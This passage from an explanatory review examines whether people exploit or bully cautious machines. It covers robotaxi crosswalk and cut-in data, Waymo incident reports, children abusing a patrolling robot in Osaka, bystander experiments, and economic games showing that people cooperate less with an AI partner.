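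Nearly everyone crossed normally. Two people clearly avoided the car by walking around it, both on a day when the hidden driver approached faster, stopped later and briefly moved forward again after stopping. Others hesitated when the car moved forward. Most were forgiving, and one person annoyed by the car said that a human driver would have provoked "a really negative reaction". In one of Liu's surveys, by contrast, 622 people said, on average, that bad driving would make them angrier if a machine did it. The anger people imagine feeling at a machine may therefore poorly predict how they react when they meet one.

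The Stanford study can't show whether people pressed the car. Pedestrians had the right of way at the crosswalk, so walking in front of it wasn't exploitation, and the researchers didn't film the same car with a visible driver for comparison. Li, Currano and colleagues (*On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors*) repeated the method with 130 people in the Netherlands and confirmed that it works outside the United States.

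In a 2025 study, Large and colleagues filmed 520 pedestrians encountering an apparently driverless car to test whether displays on its front, including one with a human face, would help people cross. The face attracted more and longer glances than the other displays. Many of the pedestrians who answered a survey said they still relied on the car's movement to decide when to cross. The experiment suggests that driving style matters to pedestrians even when a car looks driverless. It doesn't show whether they would have treated a human driver differently, because the car seemed driverless every time. In earlier field studies that the paper cites, some people played with such cars to test their sensors, while others chose to cross behind them.

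### Danger and practice

Apart from the men who overtook the Prius, hardly anyone in these experiments took a physical risk to get ahead. A crash in a simulator has little consequence, so people can gain by pressing even an ordinary driver. This may be why drivers in Trende and colleagues' experiment entered the gap in front of a human driver 69 per cent of the time once they were racing for a reward. On a real road, fear of a collision would hold more of them back. The difference in how often people press human-driven and automated cars could then grow, if they trusted the automated car enough to lose that fear, or disappear, if they trusted neither. Percentages from a simulator therefore can't be applied directly to real roads.

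Participants also had little opportunity to learn. In the Dutch road test, each man met the "self-driving" Prius six times. Participants tended to cut in more closely on later runs when they slowed down behind it before overtaking, but not when they passed without slowing down. At the parking lot, participants only moved a hand, so they couldn't learn how the car would respond to pressing. Somebody like Riley Rojas, the Austin driver who regularly goes ahead of Waymos at stop signs, finds out each time whether the car stops.

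Novelty may also have affected the results. Some of the people at Stanford stopped to photograph the car or posted about it on social media, which few would do with a car they saw every day. Familiarity might make people bolder, but it could also make them more careful if the cars turned out to be assertive, as seems to have happened with the Delft drivers. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same people for weeks at a junction they already use, with labelled and unlabelled cars that are equally ready to yield. If people pressed the labelled cars more from the start, the label would be the cause. If the difference grew over time, people would probably be learning.

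## What has happened where driverless cars operate?

Robotaxis have given people far more practice with driverless cars than any of these experiments could. The cars have been on San Francisco's streets for about four years, and Waymo alone tripled its trips to 15 million in 2025, according to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. No published study seems to have followed the same pedestrians or drivers through those years to see whether they grew bolder. The evidence comes from news stories, crash reports and the cars' recordings of surrounding traffic.

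### Incidents in the news

The New York Times gives the fullest account of the attack on Doug Fulop's Waymo in January 2026. A man punched the windows for about six minutes, tried to lift the car and threatened to kill the three passengers. Waymo's support staff told them the company would not direct the car away while someone was standing close to it, and the software doesn't let riders drive. The man moved away only when cheering bystanders distracted him. A police report supported Fulop's account. He stopped using Waymo for a time.

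AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026), which relies on one San Francisco Chronicle story, describes a similar attack in May 2026, in which two men smashed a Waymo's windows and climbed on the car with a passenger inside. The car reportedly stayed still after one of them grabbed its bumper, and remote support declined the passenger's request to move it. Like the attack on Fulop, this was bullying, and the car's caution again kept the passenger within the attackers' reach, whereas a taxi driver might have driven away.

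Some threats to passengers don't depend on the car's caution. Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo* describes a man who waved a knife at a rider and then walked away. The Waymo was stopped at a traffic light, where a human driver would probably have stopped too.

Crowds have also destroyed driverless cars. One crowd destroyed a Waymo in San Francisco in February 2024 (Mollman, 2024, *Videos show San Francisco crowd destroying Waymo robotaxi*). A man with a hatchet also chased several taxis run by Cruise, then Waymo's rival, around the city (Fortune, 2025). The same article reports that people in Los Angeles vandalised and burned Waymos in June 2025 during protests against immigration raids. Analysts estimate that each car costs $150,000 to $200,000. Other protesters have blocked driverless cars to object to the service itself. These protesters rely on the cars to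 stop, but they want to cause delay, so their numbers don't predict how many people would push in front of a car to save time.

Two cases come closer to exploitation for gain. In one, in Los Angeles in May 2025, five men on e-bikes surrounded a Waymo, exploiting its caution to stop it. They banged on its windows and demanded that the passenger, Anders Sorman-Nilsson, open up. They gave up after about five minutes without getting inside. Sorman-Nilsson thought they were thieves, and said he had felt safe because a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet.

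In the other case, two men blocked a woman's Waymo in San Francisco in 2024 to demand her phone number. KQED reports that the exchange lasted a few minutes and that the car stayed where it was even after the men had moved. It set off again after she pressed a support button, and she was late for an appointment.

People who are merely testing the cars are harder to find in the news because reports rarely establish a motive. In 2024 a San Francisco man tried to cover the sensors of a stopped driverless car with passengers inside. His motive could have been curiosity, hostility or protest. SFist reports that everybody in the city has seen or read about somebody getting in a Waymo's way or taunting it, but gives no numbers.

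News stories can't show how common any of this is. Waymo told KQED that such situations were "exceedingly rare" when it was giving about 100,000 rides a week, but it didn't give a rate. If people had trapped passengers on one trip in 100,000, it would have happened about 150 times in 2025. The few widely reported cases would fit that rate or a much lower one. Ordinary pressing, such as stepping in front of a robotaxi to save ten seconds, is even less visible because it seldom makes the news. Changing Lanes asserts that people in Phoenix have begun to do this, but gives no count.

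### What the crash reports show

Crashes are better documented, because Waymo reports them to the federal road-safety regulator. Understanding AI's review included 78 serious crashes over seven months, during which Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

| What the Waymo was doing | Crashes from behind |
|---|---|
| Waiting at a stop sign or traffic light | 24 |
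| Moving | 13 |
| Yielding to a pedestrian or vehicle | 6 |
| Picking up or dropping off a passenger | 4 |
| Standing in a line of cars that another car hit at high speed | 1 |

Half of these crashes happened where any law-abiding driver would have stopped. The six crashes in which the Waymo was yielding work out to fewer than one per 16 million miles. Even in those six, the driver who ran into the Waymo gained nothing, and the person it yielded to may have had the right of way.

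The counts also lack a comparison with human-driven cars, which get hit from behind too. The Star mentions a 2023 study in which self-driving cars were twice as likely as human drivers to be in rear-end collisions, which Waymo disputed with its own data. If the study is right, caution could be the reason, because a car that brakes earlier or more often than other drivers expect is easier to hit. But the car would brake that way whether or not anybody was taking advantage of it, so these collisions don't by themselves show that people exploit its caution.

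Some of the crashes show that a driverless car's caution can contribute to harm even when nobody is trying to exploit it. In October 2025, a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways drove onto one by mistake and stopped in the right-hand lane. Four vehicles got around it. A fifth, trying to do the same, hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. In Palo Alto, a Waymo turning right stopped in a crosswalk to yield to a cyclist, who was crossing against a red light and rode into its side. The cyclist had no right of way, but nothing suggests they were counting on the car to stop, and the crash might not have happened if the car had kept moving.

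Only one driver appears to have hit a Waymo on purpose. According to Waymo's report, an SUV cut in front of the Waymo, and the Waymo stopped. The SUV then reversed into it, pulled forward and reversed into it again. This looks like bullying, since the driver had already got ahead.

If a driver cuts in front of a Waymo and it brakes in time, the driver gains a few seconds and the regulator gets no crash report. A low number of crashes caused by cutting in could therefore mean that people seldom do it, or that the cars are good at stopping when they do. The second explanation is a serious possibility, because Waymo estimates that its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities.

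### How closely drivers cut in

The cars' recordings can capture pressing that doesn't end in a crash. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, used 25,906 clips of about nine seconds each that Waymo had released for research. They wrote a program to find every moment when a human driver changed lanes in front of the Waymo, or in front of a human-driven car within 75 metres of it. They measured the gap between the two vehicles as the driver changing lanes entered the new lane.

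| | In front of the Waymo | In front of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins found | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 metres | 9.57 metres |
| Gap under 10 metres | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gap under 5 metres | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

When cutting in, drivers typically left the Waymo about two metres less room. The difference is small compared with the variation between cut-ins, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance. It also remained when Alhuraish and colleagues compared only cases where the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h. This is the best evidence from real traffic that people may see the space in front of a robotaxi as easier to take.

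This does not prove exploitation, however. The paper also suggests that drivers may have learned that the Waymo brakes smoothly and correctly concluded that a shorter gap is safe. The Waymo also tends to leave a large space in front of it, which may simply give other drivers more choice about where to enter. Gaps under five metres were rarer in front of the Waymo than in front of human-driven cars, although exploitation would predict the opposite, since a driver who was certain that the Waymo would brake could cut in as tightly as he liked. Slow, dense traffic might explain this difference, because the cut-ins on human-driven cars happened at lower speeds.

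Alhuraish and colleagues interpret the speed of the cars cutting in as a sign that their drivers expected the Waymo to give way. But the car cutting in was usually faster than the Waymo, typically by about 7 km/h. One passage in the paper reverses this, although the entering car is faster in both the reported speeds and the worked example. A faster car pulls away from the one behind, so the Waymo has little need to brake unless the other driver then slows down, as happens in the worked example. In the two seconds after a cut-in, the Waymo typically slowed by 2.42 km/h and a human-driven car by 1.42 km/h, so by this measure the Waymo conceded about 1 km/h more.

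The measurements also have problems. The paper gives a median of 12.10 metres for the smallest distance during the lane change in front of a Waymo. It specifies that both distances run from bumper to bumper, in which case the smallest distance can't be larger than the gap at entry, which was 7.58 metres. The two figures differ by about a car's length, so one may have been measured between the cars' centres. The median lane change also lasted only 0.6 seconds, barely above the program's 0.5-second minimum, so the program may sometimes have counted other movements as lane changes. The two-metre difference is best treated as provisional until somebody repeats the analysis.

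The counts also don't show how often drivers cut in on each kind of car. The program detected about 4.5 times as many cut-ins on human-driven cars as on Waymos, but every clip has one Waymo and may have many other cars within 75 metres. If there were about 4.5 other cars on average, drivers cut in on a Waymo as often as on any other car. If there were more, drivers cut in on the Waymo more often.

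### Who goes first at a stop sign

Stop signs, where Riley Rojas says she goes ahead of Waymos, provide another test. In *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024) examined about 2,600 encounters at junctions where every approach has a stop sign, using recordings from Waymo's cars in six American cities and the ride-hailing company Lyft's cars in Palo Alto. The Lyft cars drove more cautiously, and Rahmani and colleagues conclude that human drivers took advantage of them more than of the Waymos, which were "less often bullied".

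By the paper's counts, the Waymo went first in 284 of its 474 encounters with a human driver (60 per cent), and the Lyft car went first in 213 of 496 (43 per cent). These shares don't account for whose turn it was, but Waymo's would be surprisingly high if drivers routinely forced Waymos to wait.

One of the paper's measures of aggression is the hardest braking the second vehicle needed to avoid a collision. The averages below cover encounters in which a human driver went first.

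| Second vehicle | Paths crossed | Paths merged |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.39 m/s² | 0.38 m/s² |
| Human-driven car in Waymo's recordings | 0.53 m/s² | 0.58 m/s² |
| Lyft car | 0.65 m/s² | 0.54 m/s² |
| Human-driven car in Lyft's recordings | 0.61 m/s² | 0.59 m/s² |

All of this braking is gentle, less than a tenth as hard as the emergency braking assumed in the earlier calculation of stopping distances. The Waymos needed to brake less than human drivers in the same position, and the Lyft cars about as much. So the figures are evidence of a difference between the two fleets, but they don't show that people pressed either fleet much harder than they press other human drivers. The measure may also miss some pressing, because a cautious car can slow down so early that it never needs to brake hard.

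For the second, more suggestive measure, Rahmani and colleagues estimated at each moment which vehicle would arrive first if neither changed speed. Human drivers who went ahead of a Lyft car had more often been on course to arrive second than those who went ahead of another human driver, as if they had sped up to get in front. With Waymos, the pattern was close to that between human drivers.

The Lyft cars might have caused this by hesitating. After a human driver had cleared the crossing point, a Lyft car took 7.35 seconds on average to reach it, while human drivers took 4.68 seconds. *Walking with Robots* (2026) summarises a study by Brown and colleagues, who used social media videos to examine self-driving cars in traffic. They describe a "halting problem", in which a car stops and nobody can tell whether it is yielding. Sometimes it starts to move just as the other driver does, and both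 stop again. A driver who finally goes first may only be trying to end the stand-off.

The two fleets also drove in different places, and residents of Palo Alto may have different habits at stop signs. Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge this and cite a warning, from a critique of similar studies, that an automated car's own recordings can be biased. The comparison is still a useful clue, because a general urge to exploit machines should have shown up with both fleets. People seem to have responded to how each fleet drove, as the drivers in the Delft simulator did.

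### What passengers notice

Passengers can report delays that don't appear in crash data. Deng et al. (2026) interviewed 18 robotaxi riders in China, aged 19 to 29, for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi*. One said that "other cars dare to cut in front of it" and that he wouldn't choose a robotaxi if he were in a hurry. Another described hard braking whenever other cars changed lanes or overtook, but she also said drivers in Wuhan don't necessarily yield to anybody. If so, they may cut in on human taxi drivers just as often, and robotaxi passengers may notice it more because the car always brakes.

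Some of the worst delays involved no exploitation. One rider recalled two robotaxis that met face to face at a turn and didn't move for ten or twenty minutes. In the game of chicken, this is the outcome in which both sides yield, each waiting for the other to go. Eighteen recollections can't establish how often any of this happens, but they show that a slow ride is poor evidence that someone exploited the car.

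### The missing count

To measure exploitation, researchers would need to know how often, per mile, people without the right of way make driverless cars brake, and how often they do the same to human-driven cars on the same streets. No company, city or university appears to have published such a figure. Waymo could probably work out the rate for its own cars from their recordings. Measuring the rate for human-driven cars would require similar sensors on those cars, or fixed cameras at junctions that both kinds of car use. Researchers could then repeat the count each year to see whether people were learning to exploit driverless cars.

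Official records mostly cover trouble that driverless cars cause other people, rather than people exploiting the cars. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found hundreds of incidents in government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints and videos. In these, Waymos allegedly failed to yield to pedestrians, got in the way of emergency crews or drove into construction zones. San Francisco officials told CNN that police often have to help stalled robotaxis.

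Arizona lawmakers proposed that companies report near-misses to regulators, but the bill failed to advance. Such reports would include some cases of people taking advantage of the cars' tendency to yield, along with the cars' own errors. They would still need a comparison with human drivers, because pedestrians step out in front of them too.

### Has Millard-Ball's forecast come true?

Nothing in this record resembles Adam Millard-Ball's "pedestrian supremacy", in which people cross wherever they like. Waymo tripled its trips in a year and planned to launch in 20 cities during 2026. It would have struggled to grow that fast if its cars kept getting stuck, so its growth is evidence against the extreme version of the freezing robot problem. But passengers could still be losing a few seconds at many crossings, so there may be more exploitation than appears in the news.

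The forecast also assumed that the cars would reliably yield, and Waymos don't always do so. Geoffrey Fowler, the columnist who filmed them passing him at a crosswalk, tried more than 20 times and found that they stopped for him about three times in ten, according to an excerpt on Slashdot. He could make one stop by darting into the street. The company director who spoke to Bindley said that Waymo's later shift to more assertive driving was necessary to expand in San Francisco. This suggests that passive cars were losing time there, but not that people were exploiting them.

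If people do press less than the theory predicts, one reason may be that there are still few driverless cars. If ten cars pass a pedestrian each minute and one in 50 is a robotaxi, a robotaxi comes by about every five minutes. By then the pedestrian has probably crossed through an ordinary gap in the traffic. If this explanation is right, people should press more as robotaxis make up more of the traffic.

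Habit could have the same effect. People who learned to cross among human drivers may wait for a gap without checking what kind of car is coming, as most pedestrians in the Stanford experiment seemed to do. If so, pressing should increase the longer people live alongside robotaxis, even in a city where the fleet stays the same size.

Cameras are a weaker explanation, at least for pedestrians. Sorman-Nilsson took comfort in his Waymo filming the men on e-bikes, but they stayed for five minutes anyway. California also decriminalised jaywalking in 2023, as Changing Lanes notes, so pedestrians may not care much about being filmed crossing in the middle of a block. Drivers have more reason to worry, because the cameras can record their number plates.

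Courtesy may matter more. Fowler knew that darting out would work, but wrote that it was "not how my mama taught me to use a crosswalk". Many people in the money games also gave up a gain they expected to be able to take. If pedestrians and drivers hold back out of consideration for passengers, they should make empty robotaxis give way more often than occupied ones. Researchers could test this by observing ordinary traffic, since robotaxis regularly drive empty to their next customer.

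## Why do people bully robots that do not resist?

A pedestrian who steps out in front of a robotaxi crosses the street ten seconds sooner, but a child who keeps standing in front of a robot in a corridor only holds them both up. The game of chicken doesn't predict the child's behavior, because a player who wants to get somewhere should walk on once the robot has stopped. People who stay must want something that the game's payoffs leave out, such as amusement or their friends' admiration. Depending on what they want, they might enjoy blocking the robot less if it yielded less, or they might enjoy it more.

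### Children and a robot in Osaka

Much of the evidence comes from a Japanese shopping centre. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* describes how Dražen Brščić, Takayuki Kanda and colleagues sent a remotely operated robot called Robovie 2 on patrol there. The robot politely asked anyone blocking its path to step aside, and went the other way if they ignored the request. Groups of unsupervised children blocked it on purpose, and some went on to kick, punch and insult it, including one child who called it an idiot eight times.

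The team used these encounters to build a statistical model of when abuse happens. It happened mostly when children were in groups with no adults nearby. The robot estimates its risk from how long a person has been interacting with it, how crowded the area is and whether the people around it are taller than 1.4 metres, which roughly separates adults from children. If the risk is high, it moves towards a busier area or a taller person.

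Escaping reduced abuse in the shopping centre, but Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda point out in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* (2024) that a robot has to interrupt its work to escape. As in the freezing robot problem, a delivery robot that fled from every group of schoolchildren would be safer from kicks but might never deliver anything.

Over 13 days, Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues interviewed 23 children aged five to nine who had seriously abused the robot and asked them why. Most had been curious about its reactions or had enjoyed abusing it. IEEE Spectrum reports that 74 per cent described the robot as human-like and 13 per cent as machine-like, and that half believed their behaviour was stressful or painful for it.

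These answers are evidence against the idea that children hit robots only because they think robots can't feel anything. Some of the children may have said what they thought the interviewer wanted to hear, but a child making excuses would more likely have said that the robot felt nothing. The answers don't show that looking human attracts abuse, because children who left the robot alone may have seen it the same way.

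### From blocking to kicking

In *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children* (2023), Yamada, Kanda and Tomita first traced the behaviour of nine children who had seriously abused a robot, from meeting it to walking away. They divided this behaviour into four stages: approaching the robot, mild abuse, physical abuse and severe abuse.

They then tested whether each step was associated with other children's behaviour. In 12 hours of data covering 522 children, a child was more likely to approach the robot if other children were there, and more likely to abuse it, mildly or physically, if another child was already doing the same. A further 40 hours of data included 363 children who physically abused the robot. Their abuse tended to become more serious when another child joined in or somebody encouraged it.

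These are correlations, and children who like the same kind of mischief may spend time together anyway. A robot is also easier to kick once other children have surrounded it. But if imitation explains even part of the pattern, the first child matters a great deal because others may copy them. Nishiwaki and colleagues took that view and tried to discourage a single child before others could join in.

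### An angry robot

Their experiment put 23 children, one at a time, in a laboratory room with a patrolling robot. Each child met four versions of the robot. When the child stood in its way, one version only asked the child, calmly, to stop, while the other three got angry in different ways. The "furious" robot turned from side to side, swung its arm and said things like "Get out of the way, now!" The "quiet" one looked down and spoke in a deeper and louder voice than usual, and the "scolding" one lectured the child about bullying.

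The robot's anger was measured on a scale from 0 to 100. It rose by two points for every second a child blocked the robot and fell by half a point for every second nobody did. The robot showed mild anger from 65 points and strong anger from 95, so a child had to block an initially calm robot continuously for about 33 seconds to see mild anger and about 48 seconds to see strong anger.

On average, children blocked the calm robot 4.65 times and the furious one 2.91 times, a drop of 37 per cent. The results for the other two styles didn't differ significantly from those for the calm one, but the experiment didn't show that fury worked better than scolding. None of the styles significantly reduced how long children spent blocking the robot, perhaps because a few children kept going for a very long time whatever it did.

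The children's explanations suggest why the robot's anger had a limited effect. Thirteen of the 23 mentioned curiosity or amusement, and one said, "It was scary, but I wanted to hear what the robot would say," so for a child like this the anger is part of the attraction. Many also walked beside or just behind the robot, where it didn't react because only someone in front of it counted as an obstruction.

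The furious robot's threat was also empty, since it still stopped for anyone who stood in front of it. One child observed that robots don't hit but a person might. Each child met the furious version only once, so we can't tell from this experiment whether its effect would wear off, as Hansen expected of a car that lurches at pedestrians but never hits them. An accomplice of the researchers was also in the room, and the children may have been copying the accomplice.

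### Does seeming to have a mind protect a robot?

Research on adults gives more support to the idea that people bully robots they regard as mindless. In *Mindless Robots get Bullied* (2018), Keijsers and Bartneck found that people who thought a virtual robot had less of a mind verbally abused it more. But people may also deny that something has a mind after insulting it, to feel better about what they did.

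In the same experiment, Keijsers and Bartneck expected people who felt powerful to abuse the robot more, because feeling powerful is known to make people treat each other worse and can lead them to see others as less than human. Feeling powerful instead reduced the abuse and had no effect on how much of a mind people thought the robot had. A theory of human bullying may therefore need changes before it applies to robots.

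Adults don't necessarily think that abusing robots is acceptable. In *The morality of abusing a robot*, Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) showed people 16 video clips in which either a human or a robot suffered the same abuse and violence. They found no significant difference in how morally acceptable viewers thought it was. This doesn't prove that viewers saw the two as equally wrong, and other research, which Nishiwaki and colleagues cite, found that people condemn the bullying of robots somewhat less than the bullying of humans. Similarly, viewers in one of Liu's studies were more lenient about hard braking when the victim was an automated car.

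People may also abuse a robot in a corridor with their friends even if they would condemn the same abuse in a video. Half of the children in Osaka thought that the robot was suffering and abused it anyway. If they wanted a reaction, a robot that seemed hurt would have given them one. That could explain why, according to Nishiwaki and colleagues, earlier attempts to make people pity a robot through its emotional expressions don't seem to have worked well.

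### Bystanders

In Osaka, other children made the bullying worse, but an audience can also protect a robot. In *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms* (Tan, Vázquez and colleagues, 2018), 48 adults did a memory task beside an actor who pretended to be another participant, while a small toy robot called Cozmo watched. Whenever the actor gave a wrong answer, he abused the robot, at first by swearing at it and later by shaking it and knocking it over.

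Forty-five of the 48 people set the robot upright again, 38 of them while the actor was still there. Twenty-seven said something to discourage him, such as asking why he was angry, but nobody told him outright to stop. Some of those who said they hadn't intervened thought it wasn't their place to tell a stranger how to treat an object, while others saw no need to intervene.

People didn't always help the robot because they cared about it. Pity was the most common reason, given in 18 responses, but wanting the robot to work was given in 14 and not wanting it to break in nine. One person explained, "It was knocked over and I don't have robot repair money." Passers-by could therefore still help a plain delivery robot they don't pity, because they want it to arrive or dislike seeing it on its side.

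The robot's reaction affected people's feelings more than their actions. In some sessions it ignored the abuse, in others it acted sad and then angry, and in the rest it made a sad gesture and shut down for 15 seconds. People rated the verbal mistreatment at 6.6 out of 7 when the robot shut down and at about 5.1 otherwise. The shutdown also distressed them more than the angry display did, but Tan and colleagues found no significant difference in how many people intervened. Almost everyone set the robot upright however it reacted, so there was little room for an increase.

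The angry robot annoyed some participants, and it may also have looked able to defend itself. If so, anger that deters a bully could also deter people from helping. Helping was easy in this experiment because the robot was small and the actor was a danger only to the robot. Stepping in would be riskier for someone who sees a group of men kicking a robot in the street.

### What would happen if the robot yielded less?

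The explanations for bullying lead to different predictions about a robot that stands its ground, for example by edging forward or refusing to turn back.

| Why people bully the robot | Likely effect if it yields less |
|---|---|
| They are curious about what it will do | More bullying at first, while its reactions are new, then less |
| They are showing off to friends | Little change, or more if a stubborn robot is a better challenge |
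| They think it can't suffer | Little change, since standing firm isn't a sign of feeling |
| They resent its owner or automation | More bullying, because it gets in people's way |
| Nothing bad happens to them | Less bullying, if its resistance costs them something |

Curiosity is the explanation with the most direct support for children, because they gave it as a reason in both the shopping centre and the laboratory. Showing off can't fully explain the bullying, since children in the laboratory blocked the robot with no friends present. But other children's behaviour was linked to each stage of abuse, which suggests that the presence of other children helps escalate blocking to kicking.

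If children bully robots because they expect no consequences, that would explain why abuse was less common near adults, who can tell them off. It could also explain why children blocked the furious robot less often, if they were afraid of what it might do. But both results have other possible explanations. Children who abuse robots to show off have less reason to do it in front of adults, and children who have already made a robot lose its temper may no longer be curious about how it will react.

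Some adults bully robots out of resentment, though this is an unlikely motive for five-year-olds. The activists who put cones on robotaxis in San Francisco were campaigning against the service, so a more assertive car would probably have strengthened their case. Agnieszka Wykowska, a neuroscientist quoted in Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy*, thinks people may ostracise a robot even without a grievance, because it belongs to a different category from humans. If she is right, changing how readily the robot yields should make little difference.

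Pavement delivery robots would be good for comparing these explanations because many identical machines repeat the same routes. An operator could have some robots stand firm and others call an attendant who arrives within a minute. If only the attendant reduced bullying, the risk of being caught would matter more than the robot's resistance. If bullying fell each week in both groups, people were probably losing interest. The operator would also need to record whether people walked on once the robot had stopped, to distinguish people who wanted to get past from people who wanted to bother it.

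Videos of people kicking delivery robots can't replace such a count, because they leave out the trips on which nothing happened. People in Philadelphia destroyed hitchBOT, a Canadian hitchhiking robot, as Tan and colleagues recall, but strangers had already helped it travel thousands of miles. Anyone who saw only the end of its journey would have badly misjudged how most people treated it, though the journey can't provide a rate either.

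### Agents without a body

People can't physically attack an AI agent that negotiates by email, but they can insult it, waste its time or provoke it to see what it does. Keijsers and Bartneck's participants abused a robot that existed only on a screen, so verbal abuse doesn't require a physical body. Curiosity should be a motive here too, since testing an agent is easy and physically safe. Unless they could lose an account or damage their reputation, people may also face fewer consequences than children who abuse a robot in a shopping centre, where an adult might step in.

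The findings about groups apply much less to AI agents. A buyer haggling alone with an agent has no friends to impress and nobody to copy, though people can find an audience later by posting the conversation. Usually no bystander is present to help the agent either. The high rate at which children in Osaka physically abused a robot is therefore a poor guide to how often adults will mistreat software.

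Bullying an agent may do its principal very little harm if the agent keeps answering politely. It becomes more serious if somebody who is only teasing the agent discovers that it lowers its price under pressure, because the next person may pressure it for the money. Showing anger might help, since Nishiwaki and colleagues cite an experiment in which people conceded more to a virtual negotiator with an angry face than to one with a happy face. But an agent under a stricter code that forbids bluffing might not be allowed to pretend to be angry.

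## Do people exploit a cooperative machine more than a cooperative person?

People have several reasons to misbehave toward a robot in a corridor, including its looks, its polite requests and the friends who are watching. An online money game removes most of these reasons. Participants see only the payoffs and a line of text identifying the other player as a person or an AI. If the AI plays just as people do, any difference in how participants treat the two must come from that line.

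*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, describes a recurrent finding in experiments of this kind called the machine penalty, in which people cooperate less when they know that their partner is a machine. One possible explanation is that people expect the machine to be selfish and cooperate less to protect themselves. If so, designers could help by making machines more dependable. Another possible explanation is algorithm exploitation, in which people expect the machine to cooperate and see a chance to profit. In that case, a reputation for dependability would reduce cooperation further.

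### Games that separate distrust from exploitation

Karpus and colleagues designed their 2021 experiments to distinguish between these explanations. Each participant played one game, once, because people in repeated games might cooperate just to keep their partner cooperating. In most of the games, participants also predicted what the other player would do. The participants were Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and they earned 50 cents plus a bonus of up to $2. The AI cooperated as often as human players had in the same position.

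In the Trust game, the first player can either end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses either 70 points each or 100 points for herself and nothing for the first player. Each point was worth two cents, as in the chicken game.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players choose at the same time. They get 70 points each if both cooperate and 30 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 100 and the other gets nothing. Unlike in chicken, defecting earns a player more points whatever the other player does. In the Stag Hunt, two cooperators get 100 points each, while a player who defects always gets 50 and a lone cooperator gets nothing.

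| | Effect on a player's own points of defecting against a cooperator | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected the human to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | +30 | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | +30 | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | +30 | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | −50 | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |
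| Trust, first player | −40 | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |

People cooperated significantly less with the AI than with a person only when they could gain by letting down a cooperative partner. When cooperation was also in their own interest, they risked cooperating with the AI about as readily as with a person.

Second players in the Trust game provide the clearest evidence. They already knew that the other player had cooperated, so they had no reason for distrust, yet fewer than half as many shared with the AI as with a person.

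In the Prisoner's Dilemma, slightly fewer people expected the AI to cooperate than expected a human to, which might explain part of the gap. But among those who expected cooperation, 71 per cent cooperated with a human and 54 per cent with the AI. Distrust is an even less likely explanation in Chicken, because a player who expects the other side to press does best by yielding. Among players who expected the other side to yield, 73 per cent yielded to a human and 57 per cent to the AI.

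Participants expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a person, which distinguishes the AI from a member of a rival group. According to Karpus and colleagues, earlier research found that people cooperate less with outsiders because they expect less cooperation from them.

### Do people just want to beat the machine?

A player who defects against a cooperator in chicken or the Prisoner's Dilemma earns more than by cooperating and also finishes ahead of the other player. People might therefore have defected to beat a machine, as they might at chess, rather than to earn more money.

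The Stag Hunt separates these motives. If you expect the AI to cooperate, you can cooperate too and tie at 100 points each, or defect and win 50 to 0. Winning therefore costs you 50 points, or one dollar. Since 80 per cent of participants cooperated with the AI, few seem to have been willing to give up a dollar to beat it.

The test can't rule out a milder rivalry, though. Someone who wouldn't pay a dollar to beat a machine might still enjoy beating it when that also earns them 60 cents. The six-point gap was not significant, but its margin of error is about ten points either way, so the true gap could be as large as the 13 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Among people who expected cooperation, 98 per cent cooperated with a human and 91 per cent with the AI. Karpus and colleagues attribute that difference to participants being less confident in their predictions about the AI.

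### How strong are the results?

The difference between second players in the Trust game is far too large to plausibly be due to chance. The evidence from the Prisoner's Dilemma and chicken is weaker. Karpus and colleagues reported p-values of 0.028 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.025 in chicken, but they used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. Two-tailed tests would give about 0.055 and 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

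One-tailed tests are reasonable when researchers commit to a prediction in advance. Karpus and colleagues publicly registered their plans for the last five experiments but not for the first four, which include both of these games.

In 2020 the team repeated the Trust game with 422 people and chicken with 214, using new descriptions of the AI. They told half of the participants that the AI's earnings would go to an institution it represented, and didn't tell the rest how it reasoned. People in the Trust game still exploited the AI under both descriptions. In chicken, more people cooperated than before, so the 2019 result didn't clearly repeat. Karpus and colleagues attribute this to somewhat weaker exploitation and to people being more cautious and cooperative in general, possibly because of the pandemic. Everyone in these repeats played with an AI, so they provide no evidence of how people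 would have treated a human partner in 2020.

The last experiment did include a new human comparison. Cooperation in the Trust game isn't necessarily kind, because a first player who expects the second to share will cooperate out of self-interest, to get 70 points instead of 30. The experiment therefore used a game that Karpus and colleagues call Reciprocity. The first player can stop or continue, and then the second player has the same choice. If both continue, the first player either splits four stars equally or keeps them all. Each star is worth 50 cents.

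Continuing is a favour to the first player, because the second player risks losing everything and gains nothing even if the first player then splits the stars. When a human had done them this favour, 21 of 49 first players (43 per cent) split the stars, compared with 11 of 51 (22 per cent) when the AI had. This difference would also be significant in a two-tailed test. But most first players kept everything even when their partner was human, so they were more willing to do to the AI something that people already do to each other.

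### Guilt

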